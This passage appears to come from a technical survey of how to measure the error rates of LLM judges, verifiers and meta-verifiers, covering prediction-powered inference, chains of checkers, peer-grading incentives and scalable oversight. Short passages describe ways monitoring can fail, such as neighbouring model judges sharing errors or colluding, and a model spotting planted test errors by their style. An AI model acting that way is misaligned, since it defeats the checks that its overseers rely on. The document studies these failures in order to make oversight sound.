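Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, corrects the judge's acceptance rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator computes that rate on a large set of answers, measures on a small labeled set how far the judge overstates accuracy, and subtracts the difference. If the judge accepts 90 of 200 labeled answers and 60 are correct, it overstates accuracy by 15 percentage points, so an acceptance rate of 45% on the large set gives an accuracy estimate of 30%.

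The variance now has two parts. One comes from the verdicts on the large set and becomes negligible as that set grows. The other is the variance of the gap between verdict and truth, divided by the number of labels. In the example, this gap varies more across answers than the truth does, since the judge is wrong on 27% of them. The interval is plus or minus 7.6 points, which is narrower than with the Rogan–Gladen correction but still wider than with the labels alone.

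A tuned version fixes this by giving the judge only as much weight as it deserves. Let $\bar y$ be the share of correct answers among the $m$ labeled ones, $\hat p_{\text{lab}}$ the judge's acceptance rate on those same answers, and $\hat p$ its acceptance rate on the $n$ unlabeled ones. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{lab}}).$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the evaluator ignores the judge, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the untuned method. The best $\lambda$ is the covariance of verdict and truth divided by the product of $1+m/n$ and the variance of the verdict. For the judge in the example, it is about 0.42 when there are many more verdicts than labels.

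The judge's verdicts help show whether the labeled sample has an unusually high share of correct answers. Suppose 64 of the 200 labeled answers are correct, which suggests an accuracy of 32%. The judge accepts 50% of the labeled answers but only 45% of the large set, so the sample probably has a higher share of correct answers than the large set. Because the acceptance rates differ by 5 points, the method lowers the estimate by $0.42 \times 5$, or about 2 points, to 30%.

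How much this helps depends on one number, the correlation $\rho$ between verdict and truth. With unlimited verdicts, the tuned method needs only $1-\rho^2$ times as many labels for the same precision. For a judge that gives only accept or reject,

$$\rho^2 = \frac{J^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{p(1-p)}.$$

In the example this is $0.25 \times 0.21 / 0.2475$, about 0.21. Unlimited free verdicts from this judge therefore save about 42 of 200 labels. The half-widths of the 95% intervals, in percentage points, are:

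| Method, with 200 random labels | 1,000 verdicts | Unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 5.8 | 5.6 |

The order of the last three rows holds generally. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that if the labeled and unlabeled answers come from the same source and the judge is imperfect, the Rogan–Gladen correction has a larger variance in large samples than the untuned method. They also show that for accept-or-reject verdicts the tuned method has the lowest variance possible for any standard estimator. In their simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

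They then tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 10% of each set labeled, or 41 to 49 votes. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for the tuned method and 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen, which is close to no information. The comparison does not include intervals from the labels alone, but the textbook formula gives widths of about 24 to 26 points for 41 to 49 votes. The verdicts of the two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, correlated too weakly with the votes to improve on even that small sample. Using the raw verdicts without correction was worse, since for some pairs of models the interval never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits.

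### The factor-of-two theorem

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a better formula cannot get around the limit of $1-\rho^2$, and that $\rho^2$ cannot be large for the newest models. If the judge's agreement rate (how often its verdict matches the truth) is at least 50% but no higher than the model's accuracy, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half. In that case, an unbiased estimate from randomly chosen labels, with any number of verdicts added, is no more precise than one from twice as many labels without a judge.

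Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy has lower variance than the tuned prediction-powered estimate. They use the Cramér–Rao inequality, which gives a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate. The unknowns are the model's accuracy and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the bound for accuracy equals the variance of the tuned prediction-powered estimate.

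To bound $\rho^2$, they maximize it over all sensitivities and specificities that satisfy the condition. Their extension to judges that report probabilities includes a shorter argument that makes the reason clearer. Let $r$ be the share of correct answers among those that received the same verdict. In the example, $r$ is 0.53 for accepted answers and 0.11 for rejected ones. Once the evaluator has seen the verdict, the remaining variance in whether an answer is correct is $r(1-r)$.

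Now imagine someone who guesses "correct" with probability $r$. The guess is wrong with probability $2r(1-r)$, so the variance left over is half the error rate of these guesses. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, then neither are the guesses. Their error rate is therefore at least $1-\theta$, the model's own. Dividing the variance that remains by the variance before any verdict gives

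$$1-\rho^2 = \frac{E[r(1-r)]}{\theta(1-\theta)} \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\theta)/2}{\theta(1-\theta)} = \frac{1}{2\theta} \;\ge\; \frac12.$$

In one case that reaches the limit, a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge is right about 900 of the answers. The judge's 100 errors do least damage if all are false rejections. It then accepts 800 answers, all correct, and rejects 200, of which half are correct. Only the rejected answers remain uncertain, but the evaluator still needs $1/(2\times0.9)$, or 56%, of the labels. Any other mix of errors is worse. If all 100 were false acceptances, the judge would accept every answer and its verdicts would be useless, although it would still agree with the truth 90% of the time. A high agreement rate, which people often cite in a judge's favour, therefore doesn't guarantee savings.

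The theorem assumes that the answers to label are chosen at random. In the case just described, an evaluator who labeled only rejected answers would need a ninth as many labels. But they would already have to know that the judge never accepts a wrong answer, and by the rule of three, establishing this even approximately takes hundreds of labels on wrong answers. For the judge in the earlier example, splitting the labels optimally between accepted and rejected answers raises the saving only from 21% to 25%.

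The theorem holds for any cheap source of labels, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. It also holds when the items being labeled are another verifier's verdicts, so a meta-verifier that is no more accurate than the verifier it checks can at most halve the number of human labels needed to measure that verifier's error rate.

### Measured savings

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving in human labels for models and judges current in 2024. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, they used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3 70B as judges, counting an answer as correct if the judge had chosen the same option. The saving stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when the strong judges assessed Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It also stayed below two when GPT-4 replaced the expert voters of MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set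 of questions that invite common misconceptions, the saving did not exceed a factor of two even when the strongest model they used judged the weakest.

A judge that is weaker overall may still be stronger in some subjects, so the calculation was repeated for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The saving in human labels never exceeded a factor of two when GPT-4 judged two better models, but it did in six subjects when Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged GPT-4. Letting the judge report probabilities instead of a single choice increased the saving somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the saving then slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, which is about 5 percentage points less accurate, but not for models near or above the judge's own level.

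These figures come from the formula $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which assumes unlimited verdicts, so an actual evaluation would save less. The measurements are also two model generations old. Newer judges are more accurate, but so are the models they evaluate, and the theorem depends only on which of the two is more accurate.

Savings can also fall far below a factor of two. Suppose that every question has two options and that the new model correctly answers every question the judge does, and some others. Whenever the new model is wrong, the judge makes the same mistake and accepts the answer, so the judge's specificity is zero. Dorner and colleagues show that at most one label in nine can then be saved. Without correction, the judge also reverses the ranking of such models. If the judge gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, a model that gets 850 right disagrees with it on 50 and scores 95%, while a model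 that gets 900 right disagrees on 100 and scores 90%.

### A judge better than the model

The theorem does not cover the case where the judge is more accurate than the model. Dorner and colleagues prove that the largest possible saving is a factor of $2/\varepsilon$ when the judge makes $\varepsilon \le 1$ times as many errors as the model, provided that the model's accuracy and the judge's agreement rate are both at least 50%. This factor is 4 if the judge makes half as many errors as the model, and 20 if it makes a tenth as many. Large savings are therefore possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, when there is plenty of data for training a specialized judge, or when an evaluator uses a strong model to assess a cheap one.

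These are upper limits, and a judge may fall far short of them. The judge in the 1,000-answer example assesses 73% of the answers correctly, while the model gets only 30% right, so the theorem does not limit the judge. It still saves only 21% of the labels. Because so few of the model's answers are right, the judge accepts nearly as many wrong answers as right ones, which lowers the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels.

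### When calibration and test items differ

Everything so far assumes that the labeled answers resemble the unlabeled ones, but often they don't. Evaluators collect calibration sets in advance, sometimes balancing correct and incorrect answers to study the judge's errors, and then reuse them for months on new models.

The methods depend on different things staying the same:

- Labels alone require the same accuracy in both sets.
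- The Rogan–Gladen correction requires the same sensitivity and specificity, but the accuracy may differ.
- Untuned prediction-powered inference requires the same average gap between verdict and truth.
- The tuned version requires the same average value of the truth minus $\lambda$ times the verdict. In practice this usually means that both sets must come from the same source.

Two changes to the example show what happens when these conditions fail. In one, the judge behaves as before, but the evaluator has built the calibration set so that half its answers are correct. In the other, the accuracy is 30% in both sets, but the new model's wrong answers are more persuasive, and the judge's specificity drops from 0.7 to 0.6 on them. With enough labels and verdicts to remove all sampling noise, the estimates are:

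| | Half the calibration answers correct | Specificity lower on new answers |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 30% | 30% |
| Labels alone | 50% | 30% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 30% | 44% |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 40% | 37% |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 45% | 33% |

More data would not help with any of the wrong entries, and their confidence intervals would close in on the wrong number.

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction because of the left-hand column. They argue that a fixed judge with a fixed prompt should have the same error rate on correct answers in both sets, and the same error rate on incorrect answers, even when accuracy changes. In their simulation, the test accuracy was 50% and the calibration accuracy ranged from 25% to 75%. Of the methods compared, only the correction stayed unbiased throughout. They acknowledge that a judge may also react to length or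 style, and suggest estimating its error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. This helps only with differences that the evaluator has thought of, and each group needs its own labels.

The right-hand column shows the danger of reusing one calibration set across models, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* analyses. If the judge has the same error rates on an old model and a new one, the difference between its two acceptance rates is $J$ times the difference in accuracy. An evaluator with labels only for the old model must therefore divide by $J$ to get an unbiased estimate for the new one. In the tuned formula this means setting $\lambda = 1/J$, which gives exactly the Rogan–Gladen correction. Prediction-powered inference has low variance because it uses labels on the model being evaluated, and without those labels the variance returns to that of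 Rogan–Gladen.

Dividing by $J$ also magnifies any change in the judge's behaviour. In one simulation, two models differed by 5 points in accuracy, and the judge's $J$ was 0.3 on one and 0.6 on the other. The shared correction gave a more biased comparison than the raw verdicts. In a real comparison on biology questions, reported in the same paper, the shared correction ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. When each model has its own labels, the best $\lambda$ instead shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate relies increasingly on the labels alone.

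The paper recommends estimating $J$ separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check also needs many labels. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect labeled answers for each of two models, and a judge like the one in the example, the 95% interval for the difference in $J$ is about plus or minus 0.17. A fall of 0.17 in specificity could therefore easily go undetected, and would raise the corrected accuracy in the example from 30% to 54%.

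## Theory of chains of checkers: how the regress can end at bounded cost

### The two-level bound

An evaluator who can afford only a few hundred human labels can put a meta-verifier between the humans and the verifier. As with the reference verifier earlier, every wrong verdict is one that the meta-verifier either disputes or gets wrong too, so the verifier's error rate $e_V$ is at most the rate $d_{VM}$ at which the two disagree plus the meta-verifier's own error rate $e_M$:

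$$e_V \le d_{VM} + e_M.$$

By the same argument, the meta-verifier's error rate is at most the rate $d_{MH}$ at which it disagrees with human experts plus the experts' own error rate $e_H$. Together these give

$$e_V \le d_{VM} + d_{MH} + e_H.$$

An evaluator can estimate both disagreement rates by sampling, but needs another source for the experts' error rate. Treating the experts' labels as trusted assumes that this error rate is zero.

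Suppose a verifier has given 100,000 verdicts. A meta-verifier judges a random 5,000 of the same items, and humans judge a random 250 of those. If the humans never disagree with the meta-verifier, its error rate is below about 1.2% by the rule of three. Suppose also that the meta-verifier disagrees with the verifier on 150 of the 5,000 items, or 3%. Allowing for sampling error, the disagreement rate over all 100,000 is below 3.4%, so the verifier's error rate is below 4.6%. (Each of the two limits holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%.) More checks at either level would change the bound as follows, if the disagreement rates stayed the same:

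| Machine checks | Human checks | Limit on disagreement | Limit on meta-verifier's error | Limit on verifier's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 250 | 3.4% | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 250 | 3.0% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 3.4% | 0.3% | 3.7% |

More machine checks only remove the sampling error in the disagreement rate. Even if the meta-verifier agreed with all 100,000 verdicts, the limit on the verifier's error would stay at 1.2%.

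The meta-verifier adds less to the measurement than one might expect. If the verifier's true error rate were 3% and the humans had compared their 250 labels directly with its verdicts, they would have found seven or eight errors, giving a limit between 5% and 6%. If the verifier made no errors, the direct comparison would also give a limit of 1.2%. This fits Dorner and colleagues' result that a meta-verifier saves at most half of the labels unless it is more accurate than the verifier it checks. The meta-verifier is more useful for finding errors, since it picks out 150 suspicious verdicts for a person to examine.

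The bound also combines false acceptances with false rejections. When incorrect items are rare, a random sample of 250 items contains too few of them to estimate the false acceptance rate well.

### What a longer chain costs

If each level checks a fixed fraction $r$ of the verdicts on the level below, then $N$ first-level verdicts lead to $rN$ checks, then $r^2N$ checks of those checks, and so on. The total is

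$$N(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) < \frac{N}{1-r}.$$

With $r = 5\%$, as in the example, all the checking adds less than 5.3% to the number of verdicts, however many levels there are. With $r = 50\%$, it at most doubles the number. These figures assume that every verdict costs the same. If a human verdict costs 400 times as much as a machine verdict, the 250 human checks in the example cost as much as all 100,000 original verdicts.

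The uncertainty adds up in a similar way, but from the top down. If no two levels disagree, the human sample is still consistent with an error rate of up to 3/250, or 1.2%, and the machine sample adds 3/5,000, or 0.06%. Another machine level with a sample twenty times as large would add 0.003%. Nearly all of the uncertainty therefore comes from the top of the chain, where the number of human checks determines the precision, even though nearly all of the work is done at the bottom.

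Actual disagreements don't shrink like this. If a chain has four machine levels and each disagrees with the next on 3% of items, the bound is above 9% before any humans are involved. An evaluator who only wants a fixed verifier's average error rate also doesn't need extra levels, because 300 clean labels give a bound of 1% whether the verifier has given ten thousand verdicts or ten million.

Size does matter when the checkers respond to being checked. A student who marks other students' homework may stop reading it if they know the teacher will probably never check the marking.

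### Hierarchical grading

*Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes a university class in which each of the 83 students marked five submissions per assignment. By the thirteenth assignment, 60% of the students were giving top marks to everything they graded. A grader's credit depended on agreement with the other graders, so careful students lost credit for pointing out flaws.

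The obvious remedy is for the teacher to check some graders at random. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2017), in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, work out how many checks this takes. A grader marks $k$ items and chooses an error rate $e$. Lower error rates take more effort, and $f(e)$ is the effort per item. With probability $p$ the supervisor checks one of the grader's items, and a wrong answer there costs the grader a penalty $C$. The grader's expected loss is

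$$L(e) = k f(e) + p\,e\,C.$$

If the grader lowers its error rate $e$ slightly, its expected penalties fall by $pC$ and its effort rises by $-kf'(e)$ per unit of $e$. The grader therefore chooses an error rate below a target $\varepsilon$ if $p > -kf'(\varepsilon)/C$.

For example, suppose that halving the error rate always takes the same extra effort, so that $f(e) = -\ln e$ and $-f'(e) = 1/e$. With five items per grader and a target error rate of 10%, the condition becomes $p > 50/C$. If the penalty $C$ is equivalent to 100 units of effort, the supervisor has to check more than half of the graders. In a class of 1,000, that is more than 500 checks, and the number grows in proportion to class size.

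Their hierarchical scheme avoids this growth by letting graders check each other in a tree, with the supervisor at the top. Each grader at the bottom marks $k$ items, and each grader on a higher level marks one item from each of up to $k$ graders directly below. The supervisor marks one item from each grader directly below her. A grader incurs the penalty $C$ for disagreeing with the grader above on the item they share, and nobody knows which item that is.

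With $k = 5$ and four levels of graders, there are 5, 25, 125 and 625 graders, or 780 in all. The 625 at the bottom mark 3,125 submissions. The upper levels and the supervisor add 780 repeat gradings, about 25% more work, which keeps the total just under the limit of $1/(1-r) = 1.25$ times the original grading for $r = 1/5$. A fifth level would add another 3,125 graders, but the supervisor would still mark five submissions.

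The theorem states that if every grader is rational, all have the same effort function, and

$$C \ge \frac{f'(\varepsilon)\,k}{2\varepsilon-1} = \frac{-f'(\varepsilon)\,k}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

for a target $\varepsilon$ below one half, then in every Nash equilibrium all graders have an error rate below $\varepsilon$. (In a Nash equilibrium, no grader can do better by changing strategy alone.) The proof starts at the top. Suppose the grader above is wrong with probability $e_w$. A wrong answer then brings the penalty with probability $1-e_w$ if there are only two possible answers, and a right answer brings it with probability $e_w$, so being right saves $(1-2e_w)C$ on average. As long as $e_w$ is below $\varepsilon$, this saving is large enough to make the grader below choose an error rate under $\varepsilon$ as well. The supervisor meets the target by assumption, so the first level does too,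 then the second, and so on down.

For the graders in the numerical example, the penalty must be at least 62.5. The following error rates result from three different penalties if the supervisor makes no mistakes:

| Level below supervisor | Penalty 62.5 | Penalty 50 | Penalty 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 10.0% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 9.9% | 13.3% | 23.8% |
| 6 | just under 10% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

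With the required penalty, errors approach 10% but never reach it, even in a very deep tree. With a penalty of 35, errors grow from level to level until checking fails. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues prove that the condition is tight, meaning that with any smaller penalty, graders miss the target for some effort function and some tree.

Graders also have to know their level in the tree. Otherwise, once there are more than $2k$ of them, it can be an equilibrium for everyone to give the same answer to every item, because most graders would expect their own checker to do the same. Graders don't need to know who checks them, and telling them would make collusion easier. A version of the theorem also covers graders of mixed ability. If they are good enough on average, every grader for whom the penalty justifies the effort still meets the target.

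The classroom evidence is encouraging but limited. After de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos built supervised incentives into their grading tool, the share of students who gave only top marks dropped to less than half, and the researchers think many of the remaining top marks were deserved. This is a before-and-after comparison, and it does not separate the effect of the tree from that of simpler supervision.

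### From paid graders to language models

A language model that acts as a judge receives no pay, and a penalty announced in its prompt may not affect its error rate. Training could replace payment if developers rewarded each judge for agreeing with the judge above it, and the top judge for agreeing with human labels. But the theorem requires every grader to choose the best available strategy, and training only pushes a model towards higher reward.

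The larger problem is that the theorem assumes neighbouring graders make independent errors. Suppose a grader is wrong on 9% of items, and the grader below it makes exactly the same mistakes. The lower grader is never penalised, but it would be penalised on 9% of items if it corrected those mistakes. Training would therefore reward it for keeping the errors, and the two graders would agree on every item.

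In such a case, if the supervisor marks five items and finds no errors, the two-level bound still allows an error rate of 45% among the graders directly below her. Five checks can be enough to deter a rational grader through the threat of a penalty, but measuring an error rate still takes a few hundred human labels, which the evaluator can apply directly to the bottom level. That number does not grow with the size of the tree, so the scheme still bounds human work when the graders are models, although it may no longer guarantee accuracy.

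### Spot checks and peer agreement

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that rewarding graders for agreeing with each other and checking them only occasionally can require more human checks than ignoring agreement, even though the rewards are meant to reduce checking.

In their model, a grader can read an essay carefully, which takes effort, or glance at something irrelevant, such as its length, which takes almost none and looks the same to everyone. A scheme that rewards graders based only on their reports, without knowing how the signals behave statistically, cannot distinguish between the two. Gao and colleagues show that for any such scheme, there are situations in which every grader earns more if they all report the irrelevant feature than if they all read the essays. The three judges in the earlier example who responded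 only to how polished a proof was would pass the same kind of test without colluding.

Trusted checks change this. With probability $p$, a trusted evaluator marks the essay and the grader's reward depends on agreement with that mark. Otherwise the grader gets either a reward for agreeing with peers or a fixed payment. With a fixed payment, honest work pays off once

$$p \ge \frac{c}{R_h - R_l},$$

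where $c$ is the cost of reading carefully, and $R_h$ and $R_l$ are the expected rewards in a check for an honest and a lazy grader.

Suppose there are two possible grades, careful reading takes effort worth 1 unit of pay, and agreement earns 10. An honest grader agrees with the trusted mark, or with another honest grader, 85% of the time. The irrelevant feature matches the trusted mark half the time. In a check, a lazy grader therefore earns 5 on average, and an honest grader earns 8.5. With a fixed payment for unchecked work, a check rate of $1/3.5$, or 29%, is enough to make up for the effort of careful reading.

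If unchecked graders earn 10 for agreeing with a peer instead, lazy graders earn it every time because they always agree with each other. At a check rate of $p$, each grader earns $5p + 10(1-p)$ if everyone is lazy, and 8.5 minus the cost of 1, or 7.5, if everyone is honest. The group therefore does at least as well by being honest only if the check rate is at least 50%. At that rate, a grader whose peers are all lazy would still earn less by being honest, and would need a check rate of about 71% to break even.

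Gao and colleagues prove that the fixed payment never needs more checks than peer agreement, provided that when there are no checks and effort is free, the lazy equilibrium exists and pays everyone more than honesty does. Under mild assumptions, this condition holds for every general-purpose peer-agreement scheme they knew of. The fixed payment also makes honesty the best choice whatever the other graders do. In the tree of de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, honesty is the best choice only if the graders above are honest too. But the tree needs only a fixed number of trusted checks, while checking at a fixed rate requires more as the class grows.

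Choosing which graders to check can reduce the work further. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) lets the chance of a check depend on the grade a student reports. Students in its model earn a reward only if a teaching assistant checks them and agrees. Suppose 70% of submissions are good, students and assistants each recognise the true quality 90% of the time, and students would give up a tenth of the reward to avoid the effort of grading. A fixed check rate must then be at least 62.5% to make honest grading the best choice. Checking 25% of "good" reports and 49% of "bad" ones achieves the same result, with an average check rate of only about 33% for a single student. This works because a lazy student would naturally guess "good", the more common grade, and the lower check rate makes that guess less profitable.

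An evaluator who also wants to measure the graders' error rate has to correct for the unequal sampling. In this example, each checked "good" report must count about twice as much as each checked "bad" one. Otherwise the estimate applies to a mix of reports that doesn't occur in practice.

### Who monitors the monitor

A monitor is hardest to assess when violations are rare. If everyone behaves well, a monitor who never looks and always reports "no violation" has a perfect record. David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring, even if looking takes effort and nobody else sees what the monitor observes. The employer secretly asks a worker to break the rule now and then, and ties the monitor's pay to reporting these planted violations. The monitor can't tell them from real ones, so has to look every time. Because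 workers must sometimes misbehave on purpose, the employer gets good behaviour almost always instead of always, which economists call virtual enforcement.

An evaluator can plant violations for a meta-verifier by deliberately making some verdicts wrong. In the two-level bound, these verdicts can replace human labels only for estimating how often the meta-verifier accepts a wrong verdict, because they can't be used to estimate how often it rejects a correct one. As with errors planted in correct items, wrong verdicts that occur naturally may also be harder to catch than planted ones.

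Keeping test items secret is also hard. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues point out that workers can identify items with known answers by comparing assignments and finding the ones they have in common, then take care only with those. A model, too, might recognise planted errors by their style. Mixing in natural errors that experts have already found would make this harder.

Collusion between neighbours is a more fundamental threat to a chain. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers guardians without ethical motives who monitor one another in a chain. Any two neighbours can agree, for instance through a bribe, to avoid a punishment that leaves them worse off as a pair. Strulovici proves that monitoring is then impossible if rewards and punishments are bounded. This result is consistent with the theorem about hierarchical grading, which leaves out such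 side deals, but it shows how important it is to keep graders from finding each other. Two copies of one language model can have a similar effect without communicating, since both may approve the same wrong answer.

### Escalating only the doubtful cases

Spot checks leave most errors in place, so someone who has to act on each answer might prefer to send the doubtful ones to a better checker. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study this approach in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, using a weak verifier that scores every answer between 0 and 1 and a strong verifier, such as a human expert, whose verdict they treat as the truth.

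They first assume that the scores are calibrated probabilities of being correct. For an answer with score $w$, the system can pay 1 for a strong check, accept the answer and risk a false acceptance, or reject it and risk a false rejection. The expected costs are

$$1, \qquad \frac{\lambda_1(1-w)}{1-\theta}, \qquad \frac{\lambda_2\,w}{\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is the base rate, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the weights given to the rates of false acceptance and false rejection. Acceptance is cheapest for high scores and rejection for low ones, which gives two thresholds with strong checks in between. If half the answers are correct and both weights are 5, the best policy accepts above 0.9, rejects below 0.1 and escalates the rest.

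A calibrated weak verifier saves strong checks only if its scores are often close to 0 or 1. A weak verifier that gives every answer a score equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but in this example it would send every answer to the strong verifier.

Real scores may not be calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it goes. The user sets a target for each of the two error rates, say 5%. Whenever a strong check shows that an answer is incorrect, the algorithm raises the acceptance threshold if the answer scored above it, and lowers it otherwise. A step up is 19 times as large as a step down, before a correction for how often the algorithm checks such answers. The threshold therefore settles where about 5% of incorrect answers score above it. A similar rule for correct answers moves the rejection threshold.

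The algorithm also sends a small random share of confident verdicts to the strong verifier. Without these spot checks, in the earlier sense of the term, it could accept nearly every answer without detecting that many were wrong. The checks make a guarantee possible without assumptions about the questions, the model or the weak verifier.

The false acceptance rate is guaranteed to stay below the target plus a margin that shrinks as the number $N$ of incorrect answers seen so far grows. If the smallest check rate is $q$, the largest part of the margin for 95% confidence is about $\sqrt{8.8/(Nq)}$. With a check rate of 10%, this is about 9 percentage points after 10,000 incorrect answers and 3 points after 100,000. With a target of 5%, the guaranteed limit is therefore still at least 14% after 10,000 incorrect answers, although the measured error rates in the experiments settled near their target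 of 15%.

The savings depended on the task. In an experiment on small Sudoku puzzles, a language model proposed one digit at a time and the verifiers checked each step:

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong checks only | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Escalation, error targets of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Escalation, error targets of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Weak checks only | 33.6% | 0 |

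With targets of 1%, the system used 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. The weak scores were less decisive on the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition-style math problems. There, escalation reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while using only strong checks reached 63.5% with 2.8.

Selective escalation controls how often the weak verifier's unescalated verdicts differ from the strong verifier's. This rate is the disagreement term in the two-level bound, and any errors by the strong verifier add to it. The guarantee is an average over all answers, so errors can concentrate in one subject while the overall rate stays on target. The number of strong checks grows with the number of answers, unlike a fixed sample of 250 labels, because the method corrects individual verdicts as well as estimating how many are wrong.

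### Can a finite chain certify its top?

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that the regress has "no privileged end point". In this argument, an evaluator must give the same verdict to two items it cannot tell apart. Finding out which distinctions it misses requires another evaluator that can draw them, and we must then ask which distinctions that second evaluator misses.

In Mahran's example, a judge that reads only the final answer of a worked solution cannot tell a valid solution from a flawed one with the same answer, however detailed its marking instructions are. A second judge that reads only final answers can't either. Mahran proves that adding a monitor lets a group draw more distinctions exactly when the monitor separates some pair of items that no existing member separates. In the example, a judge that reads only the reasoning would separate the two solutions.

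Suppose the verifier, the meta-verifier and the human markers in the chain of 100,000 verdicts all read only final answers, and 5% of the solutions have a correct answer but flawed reasoning. All three levels may agree on every item. An evaluator who trusts the human labels, and so sets the human markers' error rate $e_H$ to zero, would conclude that the verifier's error rate is below about 1.3%. If a correct solution requires valid reasoning, the verifier's error rate and $e_H$ are both at least 5%. The two-level bound still holds when it uses the true value of $e_H$.

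This shows that Mahran's objection applies to the top level of the chain. Adding a level above the humans replaces $e_H$ with a disagreement rate that the evaluator can measure plus the new top level's error rate. However many levels a finite chain has, the top level's error rate remains unmeasured, because comparing verdicts cannot certify that level.

The lower levels can still be useful despite this objection. If experts who read the reasoning labeled 250 of the solutions, the chance that they would see none of the flawed 5% is about three in a million. One level that draws the missing distinction is enough to reveal the problem. A meta-verifier that draws no new distinctions can still help, because it may judge what it sees more accurately than the verifier does. People choose where to stop the chain by deciding which error rate they are willing to assume, and they can base that decision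 on evidence from outside the chain. For formal proofs, they can stop at a small trusted kernel that checks every step.

### How long a chain should be

The two-level bound assumes that humans can judge a sample of the items correctly. If the items are too hard for humans, an alternative might be a chain in which each model oversees a slightly more capable one. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) addresses the length of such chains. According to Mahran's summary, the paper models oversight as a game between players of unequal capability and estimates how the probability of successful oversight depends on the gap between them.

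A simple calculation shows why such a relation can imply a best length. Suppose the odds that oversight succeeds are 10 to 1 between equally capable players and fall steadily to 1 to 1 across the full gap between the trusted overseer and the strongest model. Each additional link makes the gaps smaller but adds another point of failure. If the links fail independently and all of them have to succeed, the result is:

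| Links in the chain | Each link succeeds | All links succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 58% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 56% |
| 4 | 84.9% | 52% |

Two links are best here. A very long chain would almost certainly fail, because each link fails one time in eleven even between equals. The best number of links would be higher if the odds fell more steeply, and lower if the chance of success between equals were lower.

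Extra levels can therefore be worthwhile for oversight even though they only add disagreement terms to a bound on error. The two-level bound uses measured disagreement and human labels, while a calculation of chain length relies on a curve estimated from other tasks. Multiplying the links' probabilities also gives the wrong answer if neighbouring models share errors, and agreement along the chain won't reveal the mistake. An evaluator can check the predicted success rate on problems whose answers are known independently, for example because the errors were planted. The rule of three then applies to those problems, but extending the result to harder ones is still an assumption.

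## Formal proof: checkers small enough to trust

### Checking a matrix product

For some tasks, a mathematical proof can bound a verifier's error without any human labels. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) formalized this idea with the program checker, which receives a program and an input, runs the program, and decides whether the output is correct. If the program is right on every input, the checker must accept with high probability. If the output is wrong, the checker must reject it with high probability, whatever the program is. The checker's own work must take less time than solving the problem, so it can't solve the problem again and compare.

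Freivalds' test, from the 1970s, is a simple example. Suppose a program has multiplied two $n \times n$ matrices (square tables of numbers) and claims that $AB = C$. Recomputing $AB$ by the textbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications. The test instead draws a column $r$ of $n$ random zeros and ones, computes $A(Br)$ and $Cr$, and accepts if the two columns are equal. Each trial multiplies a matrix by a column three times, and each of these products takes $n^2$ multiplications, so one trial takes about $3n^2$. For $n = 1{,}000$, the textbook method needs a billion multiplications and twenty trials need 60 million.

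For instance, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry of $C$ should be 50. With $r = (1,1)$, the test computes $A(Br) = (41, 93)$ and $Cr = (41, 94)$, and rejects. With $r = (1,0)$, both products are $(19, 43)$, so the test misses the error. Two of the four possible choices of $r$ reveal it.

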